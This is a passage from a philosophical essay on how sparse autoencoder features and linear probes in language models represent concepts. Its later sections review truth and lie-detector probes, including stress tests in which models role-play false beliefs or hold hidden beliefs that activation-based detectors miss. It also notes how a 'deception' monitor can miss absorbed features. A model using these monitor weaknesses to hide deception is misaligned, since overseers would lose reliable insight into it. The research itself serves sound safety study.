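Even a sensible label may have exceptions because of the way autoencoders learn. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" does not activate on some words that start with S. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption among the ways autoencoders learn features in a corrupted form.

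The penalty on active features gives an autoencoder a reason to do this. Suppose the model's activation for the word "short" is

h = s + t,

where s is a direction for "starts with S", t is a direction for the particular word, and both have length 1 and are perpendicular. An autoencoder with one feature for s and another for t can rebuild h by giving each an activation of 1, for a total of 2. But if the feature for "short" has the direction (s + t)/√2 instead, it can rebuild h alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The result is just as accurate and the penalty is smaller. The "starts with S" feature then fires on "snake" but not on "short".

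The model's own activation hasn't changed. Its score along s is h · s = 1 for "short", so a probe using that direction would still detect the letter. The feature is inactive because of how the autoencoder divided up the activation, so its inactivity isn't evidence that the model failed to register the S.

Absorption therefore makes it important to say which vehicle a label describes. "Starts with S" may be an accurate label for the direction s, but as a label for the autoencoder's feature it is wrong about "short", and a more accurate one would have to list the exceptions. The later layers of the model ordinarily receive h, not the autoencoder's list of activations, so an explanation of the model's behaviour should usually be about the direction. But a safety team that monitors only a "deception" feature will miss any kind of deception that a more specific feature has absorbed, even though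 the information is in the model.

### Coffee and coffins

Researchers can also compare a feature's label with its effect on the model's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using public autoencoders for the model Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders had about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and the language model o4-mini wrote the labels.

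Some labels described their features accurately. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. The labels on features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also matched both what activated the features and how they affected the output.

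A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", whether it came from "coffee" or "coffin". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally went on to write about a coffin, but when they suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead. Both the feature's activation and its effect were tied to the token "coff", so the label described neither correctly.

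The label is probably wrong. The feature seems to help the model write "coffin" where the word is appropriate, as in the funeral sentence. On Shea's account, what a feature represents depends on what makes the system succeed, so firing there isn't an error. This makes it unlikely that the feature represents coffee and misfires on coffins.

Ronge and colleagues found a similar problem with a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The feature also fired on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and suppressing it removed the word from a passage about camera settings. Another feature, whose label related to climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

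Different features can also have the same label. Three features in different layers were all called "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and had different effects. Layer 18 had five features with slightly different coffee labels, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. After rescaling, only two of the five lists got their strongest response from the intended feature. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself, but did fire on "cup of poison".

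Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how many labels are wrong. They also point out that a mismatch can arise because the feature combines several human concepts, because the label describes a clear feature badly, or because the steering failed. For instance, a small amplification of the tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger one produced tennis, but this isn't good evidence that the feature should be labelled "soccer".

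### Who decides what the examples have in common?

A labelling model infers a concept from a set of examples, but philosophers have long argued that the same examples can fit several concepts. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) applies this argument to vision models. In one experiment, researchers concluded that a network had learned the concept "airplane" while learning to recognise hangars and airfields. Räz replies that this conclusion requires human interpretation.

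The researchers had used network dissection, a method that compares the parts of an image that activate a unit with the regions that show each concept on a list. If the right concept isn't on the list, the method labels the unit with the wrong concept that matches best. Räz compares this with Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation we have thought of may be false because we haven't thought of the true one.

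People can look at the images instead of using the list, but then they may see a plane where the network responds to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Räz connects this with W. V. Quine's argument about the indeterminacy of reference, since the same part of an image can support more than one meaning. Combining several methods would help to some extent, as would using artificial images, which can separate properties that usually occur together.

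Language models can write labels without a fixed list, which partly answers the "bad lot" argument. But they are still limited to descriptions they can produce, and they may be biased toward familiar ones. For example, a model may label a feature that responds to the token "coff" as "references to coffee", which is a much more natural phrase, especially if all the examples in the prompt are about coffee.

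In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) thinks that human interpreters are biased towards finding human concepts. He also argues that network dissection's numbers are less impressive than the claims made for it. The method divides the overlap between a unit's active region and the region showing the concept by the total area they cover together, and it counted a unit as a detector if the result was above 4%. If an airplane and the active region each cover 100 squares of an image and share only 8, the result is 8/192, or just over 4%, so the unit could pass. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane".

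Like Harding, Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it both responds to the concept and affects the network's predictions. Removing units that supposedly detected a concept reduced performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. He takes this as evidence against the claim that single units represent human concepts. It isn't evidence against representation by directions spread over many units, and he leaves open that networks learn human concepts in some distributed form.

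### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even when a label describes what activates a feature, the network may not have learned that feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing.

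The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores. The difference was clearer in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. As a control, the team replaced each word in the trained model's input with fresh random noise, so that "coffee" had a different starting vector every time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

A network with random weights can still process words consistently. When "coffee" has the same starting vector every time and passes through the same fixed weights, an autoencoder can learn a feature that fires on it, and a labelling model can describe that feature correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply preserve structure already present in language, where each word or topic is rare. They also consider whether these networks might add to that structure.

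The features themselves did differ. To measure this, the team calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that fires on only one token has a spread of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features there were more abstract. In the random ones it stayed lower, so many of their features were probably detectors for one or a few words. Such features are easy to label, which may be why they score well.

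The result is awkward for the tracking view but doesn't refute it. The view implies that an untrained network represents the word "coffee", even though its output is gibberish. A supporter can accept this, since the random network does carry information about its input. But then a model can represent a concept without having learned anything, and we would need another word for what interpretability researchers hope to find.

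Accounts that require more than tracking can reject the random network's features as representations. Training never selected them for any effect on the network's predictions, so on the selection account, detecting words is not their function. The features do affect the output, since later layers process them, but there is no task that the network performs well and would perform worse without them, so Harding's test for use has no loss of performance to measure.

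Unlike the random network, the autoencoder was trained. A selection theorist might therefore say that its "coffee" feature has a function, because training kept the feature for helping to rebuild the activations the word produces. But that function would belong to the autoencoder, so it wouldn't show that the random network represents coffee.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they froze the directions used to rebuild activations at random values. In another, they froze the directions that determine when each feature fires, so the autoencoder learned only the thresholds and how to rebuild the activations. In a third, the rebuilding directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

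They report that the baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on labels (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing particular facts (0.73 against 0.72). If these tests measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's true features, the fully trained ones should have done much better.

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, a cosine of 0.6 is high. So these autoencoders could still learn quite a lot about the model. The baselines give good reason to doubt what the scores establish, but they don't prove that the fully trained features are meaningless.

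Artificial data gave a more direct test, because the researchers knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They built activations with 100 numbers each from a set of 3,200 directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder rebuilt the activations fairly well, with an explained variance of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly found the most frequent ones. If real models are similar, a list of labelled features may leave out most of the rarer features, even if every label is accurate.

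### Describing a feature by its effects

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on a model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words connected with reputation. No simple description fits the inputs that activate it, and its detection score is only 0.6.

For such features they propose intervention scoring. They amplify the feature while the model writes, give the resulting text to a scoring model, and measure how much more probable it finds the label than when it reads ordinary output:

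S = average ln p(label | steered text) − average ln p(label | ordinary text).

If steering doubles the label's probability every time, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The comparison should use interventions of equal strength, because almost any feature would be easy to label if it were amplified until the model wrote only one word, such as "coffee".

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a poor score on one test may only mean that the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe the feature's effect, or the reverse. For example, "anger" might poorly describe the messages that activate a direction, while "apologises" would describe its effect well. Real autoencoder features also scored differently on the intervention test from those of a randomly initialised autoencoder. But Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, which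 also intervenes on the model, showed no advantage for fully trained autoencoders. So an intervention isn't automatically a stricter test than a correlation, because its strictness depends on what the researchers change and what they count as success.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

Another approach uses the model to explain its own features. Paulo and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which researchers write a prompt requesting the meaning of a placeholder word, then insert a feature's activation at the placeholder's position. The model continues the prompt with text related to the feature. The method grew out of Patchscopes and SelfIE, two earlier methods that also use a language model to describe its own internal states.

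A sentence such as "the customer is angry because the refund is late" can express more than a label such as "anger". The extra detail makes the sentence more useful if it is accurate, but also gives it more ways to be wrong. The activation might contain only the anger, and the model might add the late refund because that is a common reason for complaints.

A researcher would have to test each part of the sentence separately. For example, they could change the reason in the customer's message, keep the anger the same, and see whether the description changes. A change would show that the activation carries information about the reason, but not that the model uses it.

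### What developers claim from labelled features

According to Ronge and colleagues, Anthropic claimed in papers from 2023 and 2024 that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features, which researchers can use to steer a model. In the 2023 paper, the company also acknowledged that some features might not have a clean interpretation. In another 2024 paper, it treated automatic labels as hypotheses and used steering to see whether the outputs changed in intuitive ways.

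Steering is a reasonable check, but it can seem to confirm a false label if researchers try only obvious prompts. Suppressing the "coff" feature in a sentence about breakfast would probably have made the model avoid coffee, which would have seemed to support the label "references to coffee". The funeral sentence was informative because "references to coffee" and "the token 'coff'" lead to different predictions about it.

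Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic chose the concepts for their emotion vectors first and supported their main claims with steering. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in *From Stories to Features*. They found that even when the concept is chosen first, a single word doesn't determine a direction, because the direction also depends on which opposite the researchers choose. This approach avoids guessing a label afterwards, but it can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

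Companies that use AI systems have also begun to rely on labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two researchers at the bank Barclays, presents a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent needs to use a tool, such as a database search, and how risky its next action is. The monitor uses autoencoder features, and a language model labels a small number of them based on the examples that activate them most strongly.

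A probe on the raw activations predicted better, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the features because people can inspect them when investigating a warning. That advantage depends on the labels being accurate. If a feature labeled "credentials" fires on any long string of characters, an auditor who reads the label will get a clear but false explanation of the warning.

They also removed highly ranked features to see whether the monitor's prediction changed. They note that this tests what the monitor relies on, not what causes the agent to use a tool. Testing the cause would require changing the features while the agent was choosing its action, which they leave for future work.

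### A hypothesis or a convenient name?

One could reply to all these failures that a label is only a name. Astronomers can call a crater "Copernicus" without claiming that it resembles him, and "the coffee feature" is easier to remember than "feature 30028 in layer 29". On this view, the name is a stipulation, so it can't be false even if the feature fires on coffins. Two features with the same name would only be inconvenient.

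Researchers sometimes use labels merely as names, especially when they need to refer to a feature they haven't studied yet. But such a name gives no reason to expect anything of the feature, so there would be no point in measuring the name's precision or recall, and an auditor would learn nothing from seeing it beside a warning.

Reading a label as a hypothesis fits these uses much better, and it agrees with Freiesleben's call for claims about concepts that evidence could refute. It also explains why the label "references to coffee" was already wrong when o4-mini wrote it, before anyone tried the word "coffin".

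A short label often combines several hypotheses. "References to coffee" could mean that the feature fires on text about coffee, that amplifying it makes the model write about coffee, or that the model uses it to keep track of coffee as a topic. The first can be true without the others. Amplifying Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature makes the model write about reputation, but no simple description of the text it fires on is correct.

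Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about what a feature represents and more about which effects they can reliably predict from changing it. That is sensible advice for somebody who only wants to control a model. But predicting those effects in a new situation requires a description of the feature that goes beyond the cases already tested. For example, someone who thinks the layer 29 feature is about coffee would expect suppressing it to leave a story about a funeral unchanged, while someone who thinks it is about the letters "coff" would expect it to affect the word "coffin".

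## Does a failed attempt misrepresent the concept or represent nothing?

Someone can replace a wrong label without changing the feature, but it is less clear what a wrong score shows about a probe. Suppose an anger probe gives a calm message a score of 0.9. The probe might be a good detector of anger that made a mistake, it might be a good detector of something else, or it might not detect anything.

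### Three ways to fail

Suppose we test three anger probes on 100 angry messages and 100 calm ones, with half of each kind in capitals. The first probe fires on 90 angry messages and 10 calm ones, so it tracks anger with occasional errors. The second, as in case B, fires on exactly the messages in capitals, 50 angry and 50 calm. The third, as in case D, also fires on 50 of each, but at random.

The second and third probes are equally bad at detecting anger. The difference between them shows only when someone tests them on capitals, which the second detects perfectly. So a score at chance shows only that, on those messages, a probe didn't track the property the tester was checking for. A probe that looks like case D may still be tracking something nobody has thought to check.

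Most people would say that the first probe misrepresents ten calm customers as angry. It is harder to say this of the other two, because something can misrepresent anger only if it represents anger. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a room at 20 misrepresents the temperature, whereas a stone in the same room fails to give the temperature without misrepresenting it. The difference must come from whatever makes the thermometer's reading about temperature even when it is wrong. If we know only that a probe failed to detect anger, we can't tell whether it misrepresents anger or doesn't represent it at all.

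The same condition applies inside a model. On Harding's test, a state can misrepresent something only if the later layers use it.

### Targets and contents

Cummins (1996) starts with error in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, whereas most philosophers start with a theory of representation and then try to make room for error. His main example is a chess program that looks ahead through a series of moves and needs to represent the resulting position. It builds a table describing a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move it was considering.

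In Cummins's terms, the target is the position the program needed to represent, and the content is the position the table describes. An error is a mismatch between them. The target depends on what the program is producing the table for. If it stores the table as the current position, for instance, the target is the current position, even if the table describes a different one. The same table could therefore be correct when stored in one place and an error when stored in another.

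This also separates error from falsehood. Cummins imagines a student who has to choose the best description of a finding about reading. The student picks "Letters are more easily recognized in the context of words than alone". That statement is true, but it is the wrong answer because the finding also covers pronounceable non-words.

In case B, the target is whether the writer is angry, but if tracking determines content, the probe's content is that the message is in capitals. The high score for "HAPPY BIRTHDAY TO YOUR TEAM" is then an error. Strictly, a high score for a furious message in capitals also misses the target, as the student's true answer did, because the company didn't want to know whether the message was in capitals. The probe might be useful whenever capitals go with anger, but it would never represent anger correctly.

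Case D depends on whether the vehicle has content that doesn't come from its success. Suppose a bug makes the chess program fill its table at random, always with a possible arrangement of pieces. Each table would still describe a position, because the program reads tables in a settled way, but the position would nearly always be wrong. So even an attempt that succeeds only by luck can misrepresent. The words "the writer is angry" on an engineer's screen also have independent content, since their meaning comes from English, but the direction behind them does not. On this view, the words on the screen misdescribe the calm customers in case D, while the direction represents nothing.

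Cummins thinks that a representation represents whatever shares its structure, as the lines on a map share the arrangement of the streets. Millikan (2021) objects in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that some rule will match any complicated object to almost anything, so to know what a map represents, we have to know how its user is designed to read it. The objection is even stronger for probes, because a single score has hardly any structure to share. The distinction between target and content is still useful for probes, but we need another theory to explain what determines their content.

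In another chapter of the book, *More about Error*, Cummins describes "forced errors", in which a system has no correct option. If a probe can output only "angry" or "calm", it has no right answer for a frightened customer. Better tracking wouldn't help, because the fault is in the choice of outputs.

### Broken gauges and painted dials

Dretske's view that people give instruments their functions makes it easier to count a failed probe as representing its concept. Cummins quotes a definition from Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". In plainer words, a device's state means that a thing is in a certain condition if the device has the function of indicating the thing's condition and performs this function partly by being in that state when the thing is in that condition.

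A fuel gauge does its job partly by pointing to "full" when the tank is full. If the needle sticks there while the tank empties, it still means that the tank is full, so a broken gauge can misrepresent the fuel level.

Suppose a manufacturer saves money by painting a needle on the dashboard. The manufacturer can announce that the needle's function is to indicate fuel, but the needle can't perform that function, so it doesn't meet the second condition. It seems more natural to call it a fake gauge than a broken one. A real gauge that left the factory without its wire is harder to classify, because it has never worked but other gauges of the same design do. Cummins points out that Dretske's definition makes sense only for types of state, because a single reading can't vary with anything. If the type is what matters, the unwired gauge is a faulty member of a type that works.

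The answer in case D then depends on the probe's type. If an engineer trains an anger probe at each of thirty layers and only one fails, that one is like the unwired gauge. A probe trained to predict next week's lottery numbers from customers' messages is more like the painted needle, since no probe of that type has ever worked. But the definition leaves open how broad a type should be, and the lottery probe also belongs to the broader type of linear probes, many of which work.

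Case B is easier. A traditional fuel gauge responds to the height of a float, which corresponds to the amount of fuel unless the car is on a hill. The probe could similarly indicate anger by responding to capitals, and it would then misrepresent the birthday message as angry, just as the gauge misrepresents the amount of fuel on a hill. But if the company moves the probe to a chat service where capitals have nothing to do with anger, the probe can no longer indicate anger there, whatever its designers want.

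Cummins objects that Dretske's definition gives a state's target rather than its content. This seems right, at least for the stuck fuel gauge needle. The needle's function explains why it should vary with the fuel level, but at present it doesn't vary with anything.

### Functions that are rarely performed

On Millikan's account, a thing can have a function it hardly ever performs. Nearly all sperm cells die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded explain why sperm cells exist.

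A signal can be useful even if it is usually wrong. In *More about Error*, Cummins describes a field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks. Suppose 5 of the 100 birds it sees are hawks, and it runs from all 5 and from 40 of the crows. Only 5 of its 45 alarms are correct, but a slower and more accurate system might get it eaten. Cummins uses the example to distinguish a system's accuracy from its effectiveness. On Millikan's account, the alarm can represent a hawk even though it is usually false, because the rare correct alarms explain why mice have it.

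Training can produce similar results. In the earlier gradient descent example, the anger direction lowered the loss by 0.92 on each angry message that activated it and raised it by 0.18 on each calm one. If the direction fired on four calm messages for every angry one, the 0.92 decrease would outweigh the total increase of about 0.73, so training would tend to keep a direction that was wrong four times out of five.

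This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a principled threshold of success, because it requires past successes to have done enough good to explain why the item is there. The accuracy needed to meet it depends partly on how much harm errors do. If unnecessary apologies did more harm, the same direction might fall below the threshold without becoming less accurate.

The threshold seems to exclude the probe in case D, which has never done better than chance. But suppose an engineer tries 20 random directions on ten messages, half of them angry, and keeps the best. There is about a two in three chance that at least one direction gets eight or more right by luck. The chosen direction's past successes explain why the engineer kept it, although it will be right only half the time from now on. Millikan also asks how earlier items managed to succeed, and here the only explanation is luck.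 So the direction probably doesn't acquire the function of detecting anger, which means that some past success isn't enough by itself.

Teleosemantic theories disagree about case B. Capitals may have gone with anger during training and no longer do. Harding notes that some of these theories don't count a failure as misrepresentation if the component works as before but the environment has changed. On those theories, the high score for the birthday message would be correct. For Millikan, it could still be wrong if responding to capitals used to help only because the customers were angry.

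### Faithful and unfaithful representation

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with discredited models. In 1904 J. J. Thomson described the atom as a positively charged sphere with electrons embedded in it. The model is badly wrong, but it is still a model of the atom, since it could hardly be wrong about the atom otherwise.

Mauricio Suárez proposed in 2004 that a model represents something if it points towards that thing and lets competent, informed people draw specific conclusions about it, even if those conclusions are false. Gabriele Contessa similarly separated representing a target from representing it faithfully, and held that a model is faithful to the extent that the conclusions people draw from it are true of the target.

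On this view, the probes in cases B and D both represent anger for the people who use them, because an operator who sees a score of 0.9 can conclude that the customer is angry. The probe in case B is fairly faithful where capitals go with anger and unfaithful elsewhere, while the one in case D is simply unfaithful. This view requires no threshold of success, and it fits the way people talk about a "failed anger probe" better than the other accounts do.

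The drawback of this view is that it tells us about the operator and not the model, since later layers don't interpret a score as a model of anything. Suárez's condition also seems to imply that the probe in case D stops representing anger once the team learns that it scores at chance, because an informed operator will then draw no conclusions from it. This is odd, since the probe itself hasn't changed.

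### Truth probes that failed on "not"

Researchers have tried to train probes that read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. One hope is to detect when a model outputs a statement that its activations mark as false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes using about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals and cities. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

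Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA 30b and got similarly good results. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The table shows the probes' accuracy for scientific facts.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on more data |
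|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes did worse than chance on negated scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes on all the original topics, including the same facts without the negation, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes did only slightly better than chance on the negated scientific facts.

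It isn't clear what the original probes tracked. If they had ignored the word "not", they would have been wrong about a negated statement whenever they were right about the unnegated version, for an accuracy of about 18%. If they had tracked "true and contains no negation", they would have rejected every negated statement and been right about half the time. Their actual accuracy was between these two figures. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

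They doubt that better data can solve this completely. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can confidently label, so they must leave out ones like "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true statements that remain tend to share other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to check online. A probe that tracked one of those properties would pass the same tests.

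Collin Burns and colleagues had avoided labels altogether. In their method, a probe receives a statement and its negation and gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. For example, 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001. But a probe can reduce the loss to zero by giving 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it.

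Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the adjustment didn't work in Levinstein and Herrmann's version. In the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to statements with one. Its accuracy on truth was 55%. This probe belongs with case B because it detected "not" very well, though someone who looked only at its accuracy might put it with case D. In layer 52, the probe achieved a low loss in some other way that Levinstein and Herrmann didn't identify, and its accuracy was 50%.

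Requiring more logical consistency wouldn't necessarily have helped. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is 1. A probe can therefore give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 while tracking "true and widely believed".

### Do truth probes generalise now?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in capable models, probes trained only on simple statements worked well on logical variations of them and on short questions. It also warns that the probes may not measure "truth". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, and that transfer succeeded only when the two tasks' probes had similar directions. These results are compatible, because a probe might work on a reworded statement and still fail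 on a different task.

The layer a probe is trained on makes a large difference. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. These probes seem to have learned something like whether the city and country match, but a match makes a negated statement like "The city of Paris is not in France" false. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that worked for both kinds of statement.

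Layer choice is unlikely to explain all of Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since the three layers they probed (52, 56 and the last) all come late in a 60-layer model. But they used a different model, and their supervised probes were small neural networks rather than single directions.

A probe with an AUROC near 0 on negated statements still carries information, because reversing its scores would make it almost perfect. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to somebody who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, an accurate probe doesn't show that the model itself treats a statement as true.

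Other failures are closer to case D. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities got an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on the longer lists got 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction. For equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even a probe trained on such equations got just 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. The study covers models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and truth might be present in a form that linear probes can't detect.

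The most demanding recent tests involve role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to play characters with false beliefs, such as an astronomer who thinks the sun goes round the earth. They then checked whether probes ranked the model's ordinary, true answers above the character's false ones.

At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The team therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. For example, a model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets might answer "(13)" or "[11]". These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

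| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The team's new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

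The results in the last column suggest that the older probes respond strongly to whether the model is following instructions, but they don't show that truth has no effect on the probes' scores. Suppose a probe computes T + 1.5N, where T is 1 for a true answer and N is 1 for one that follows instructions. It scores "(13)" at 1 and "[11]" at 1.5, so it ranks the false answer higher even though truth raises its score. The third and fourth probes in the table did well when both answers followed the same prompt, which would be surprising if these probes tracked only instruction-following.

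The new probe was also trained on simple facts, but its training data included questions where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. This separated truth from obedience to the prompt, so its perfect score in the last column isn't surprising. Its result with the character prompts is more impressive because it was never trained on them. Even so, von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounders to remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for particular confounders but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

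In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and checked for those beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

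### What the failed probes represented

The accounts give different answers for the probe that detected "not". For Suárez and Contessa, it represented truth unfaithfully, because its makers read its output as the probability that a statement was true. Truth is also its target under Dretske's definition, but the probe probably had no way of indicating truth, so it may be closer to the painted needle. If we use Cummins's distinction and let tracking determine content, the probe represented the absence of "not" and missed its target. On a selection account it may not have failed, because training rewarded it for giving confident, opposite answers to the two statements in each pair, which it did very well.

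In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein ask instead when something inside a model is worth calling a belief. One requirement is accuracy on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. They see no point in calling a state a belief if it tracks truth badly and its mistakes don't affect the model's performance. A state should also give consistent answers when a statement is reworded or combined with others, and work the same way across subjects.

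Their last requirement is that the model use the representation. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the representation. Use is harder to test here than in the case of grammatical number, because a model needs accurate beliefs both to inform people and to deceive them, so changing a belief can affect its answers in different ways.

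Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree and set no threshold. They also consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because anything that represents truth can give a particular statement the wrong value. For a model's own states, it seems right that a state must meet the requirements well enough, over enough statements, to count as representing truth before it can misrepresent any one of them. The probe that detected "not" didn't meet them well enough, but its failure doesn't show that the model had no representation of truth. A better probe, or one at another layer, might have found one.

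Even the best recent probe leaves some doubt about what it represents. Von Klinski and colleagues used only questions that the model ordinarily answers correctly, so the probe could be tracking either what is true or what the model would ordinarily say. To separate the two, researchers would need questions that the model consistently gets wrong. If the probe gave one of those wrong answers a high score, it would be mistaken as a truth probe but might be correctly tracking what the model believes.

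## Is there one correct account, or does it depend on the purpose?

The accounts disagree about what the failed truth probes represented and whether the direction in case C represents anything. Perhaps only one account is correct. But people have different reasons for asking what a feature or probe represents, and an account that suits one purpose may not suit another.

Suppose three people at the customer-service company are interested in anger. The engineer who built the probe wants to know whether it works, so she counts it as an anger probe even if it detects anger badly. An analyst who wants to count angry messages needs something that tracks anger, whether or not the model uses it. A developer who wants to stop unnecessary refunds has to find whatever the refunds depend on. On this view, accounts based on intention, tracking and use meet different needs, and we shouldn't expect one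 account to meet them all.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues, who come from neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, take a similar view. They distinguish three ways researchers use the word "representation", which they call levels, and ask what each is good for, instead of defining the word.

| A state represents something if it... | This helps researchers find out... | It leaves open... |
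|---|---|---|
| carries information about it (Level 1) | what the state depends on | which of the many things it varies with is its content, and when it is wrong |
| carries information that is useful for a task, in a format the system could use (Level 2) | how the system might perform the task | which task matters, and whether the system really works this way |
| also affects what the system does (Level 3) | how the system does perform the task | the exact content and format, and states that will matter only later |

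Level 1 is so permissive that a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. This suits machine-learning researchers who want to study the mathematical properties of activations without first arguing about whether they are representations. But it gives most states too many contents. Under Level 1, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and part of a texture.

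Level 2 adds a task and a reader. The texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find the way through, but it might help the rat climb out. The retina carries information about which object somebody is looking at, but a simple decoder couldn't read it there. Later stages of the visual system can't add to this information, and generally lose some of it, but they make it easier to use. Layers that gather scattered signs of anger into a single direction do the same. They add no information about the message beyond what was already in the tokens, but they let a later layer read the anger with a weighted sum. Whether a format is usable also depends on the reader. An encrypted file represents its original contents only for people with the key.

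At level 3, a state counts as a representation only if it has an effect. In some experiments, people watch a field of moving dots and judge which way the dots are moving on average. Their nervous systems have states that carry information about many individual dots, but perhaps only some of those states affect the judgement, and only those would count as representations. The direction in case C qualifies at the first two levels but not at level 3.

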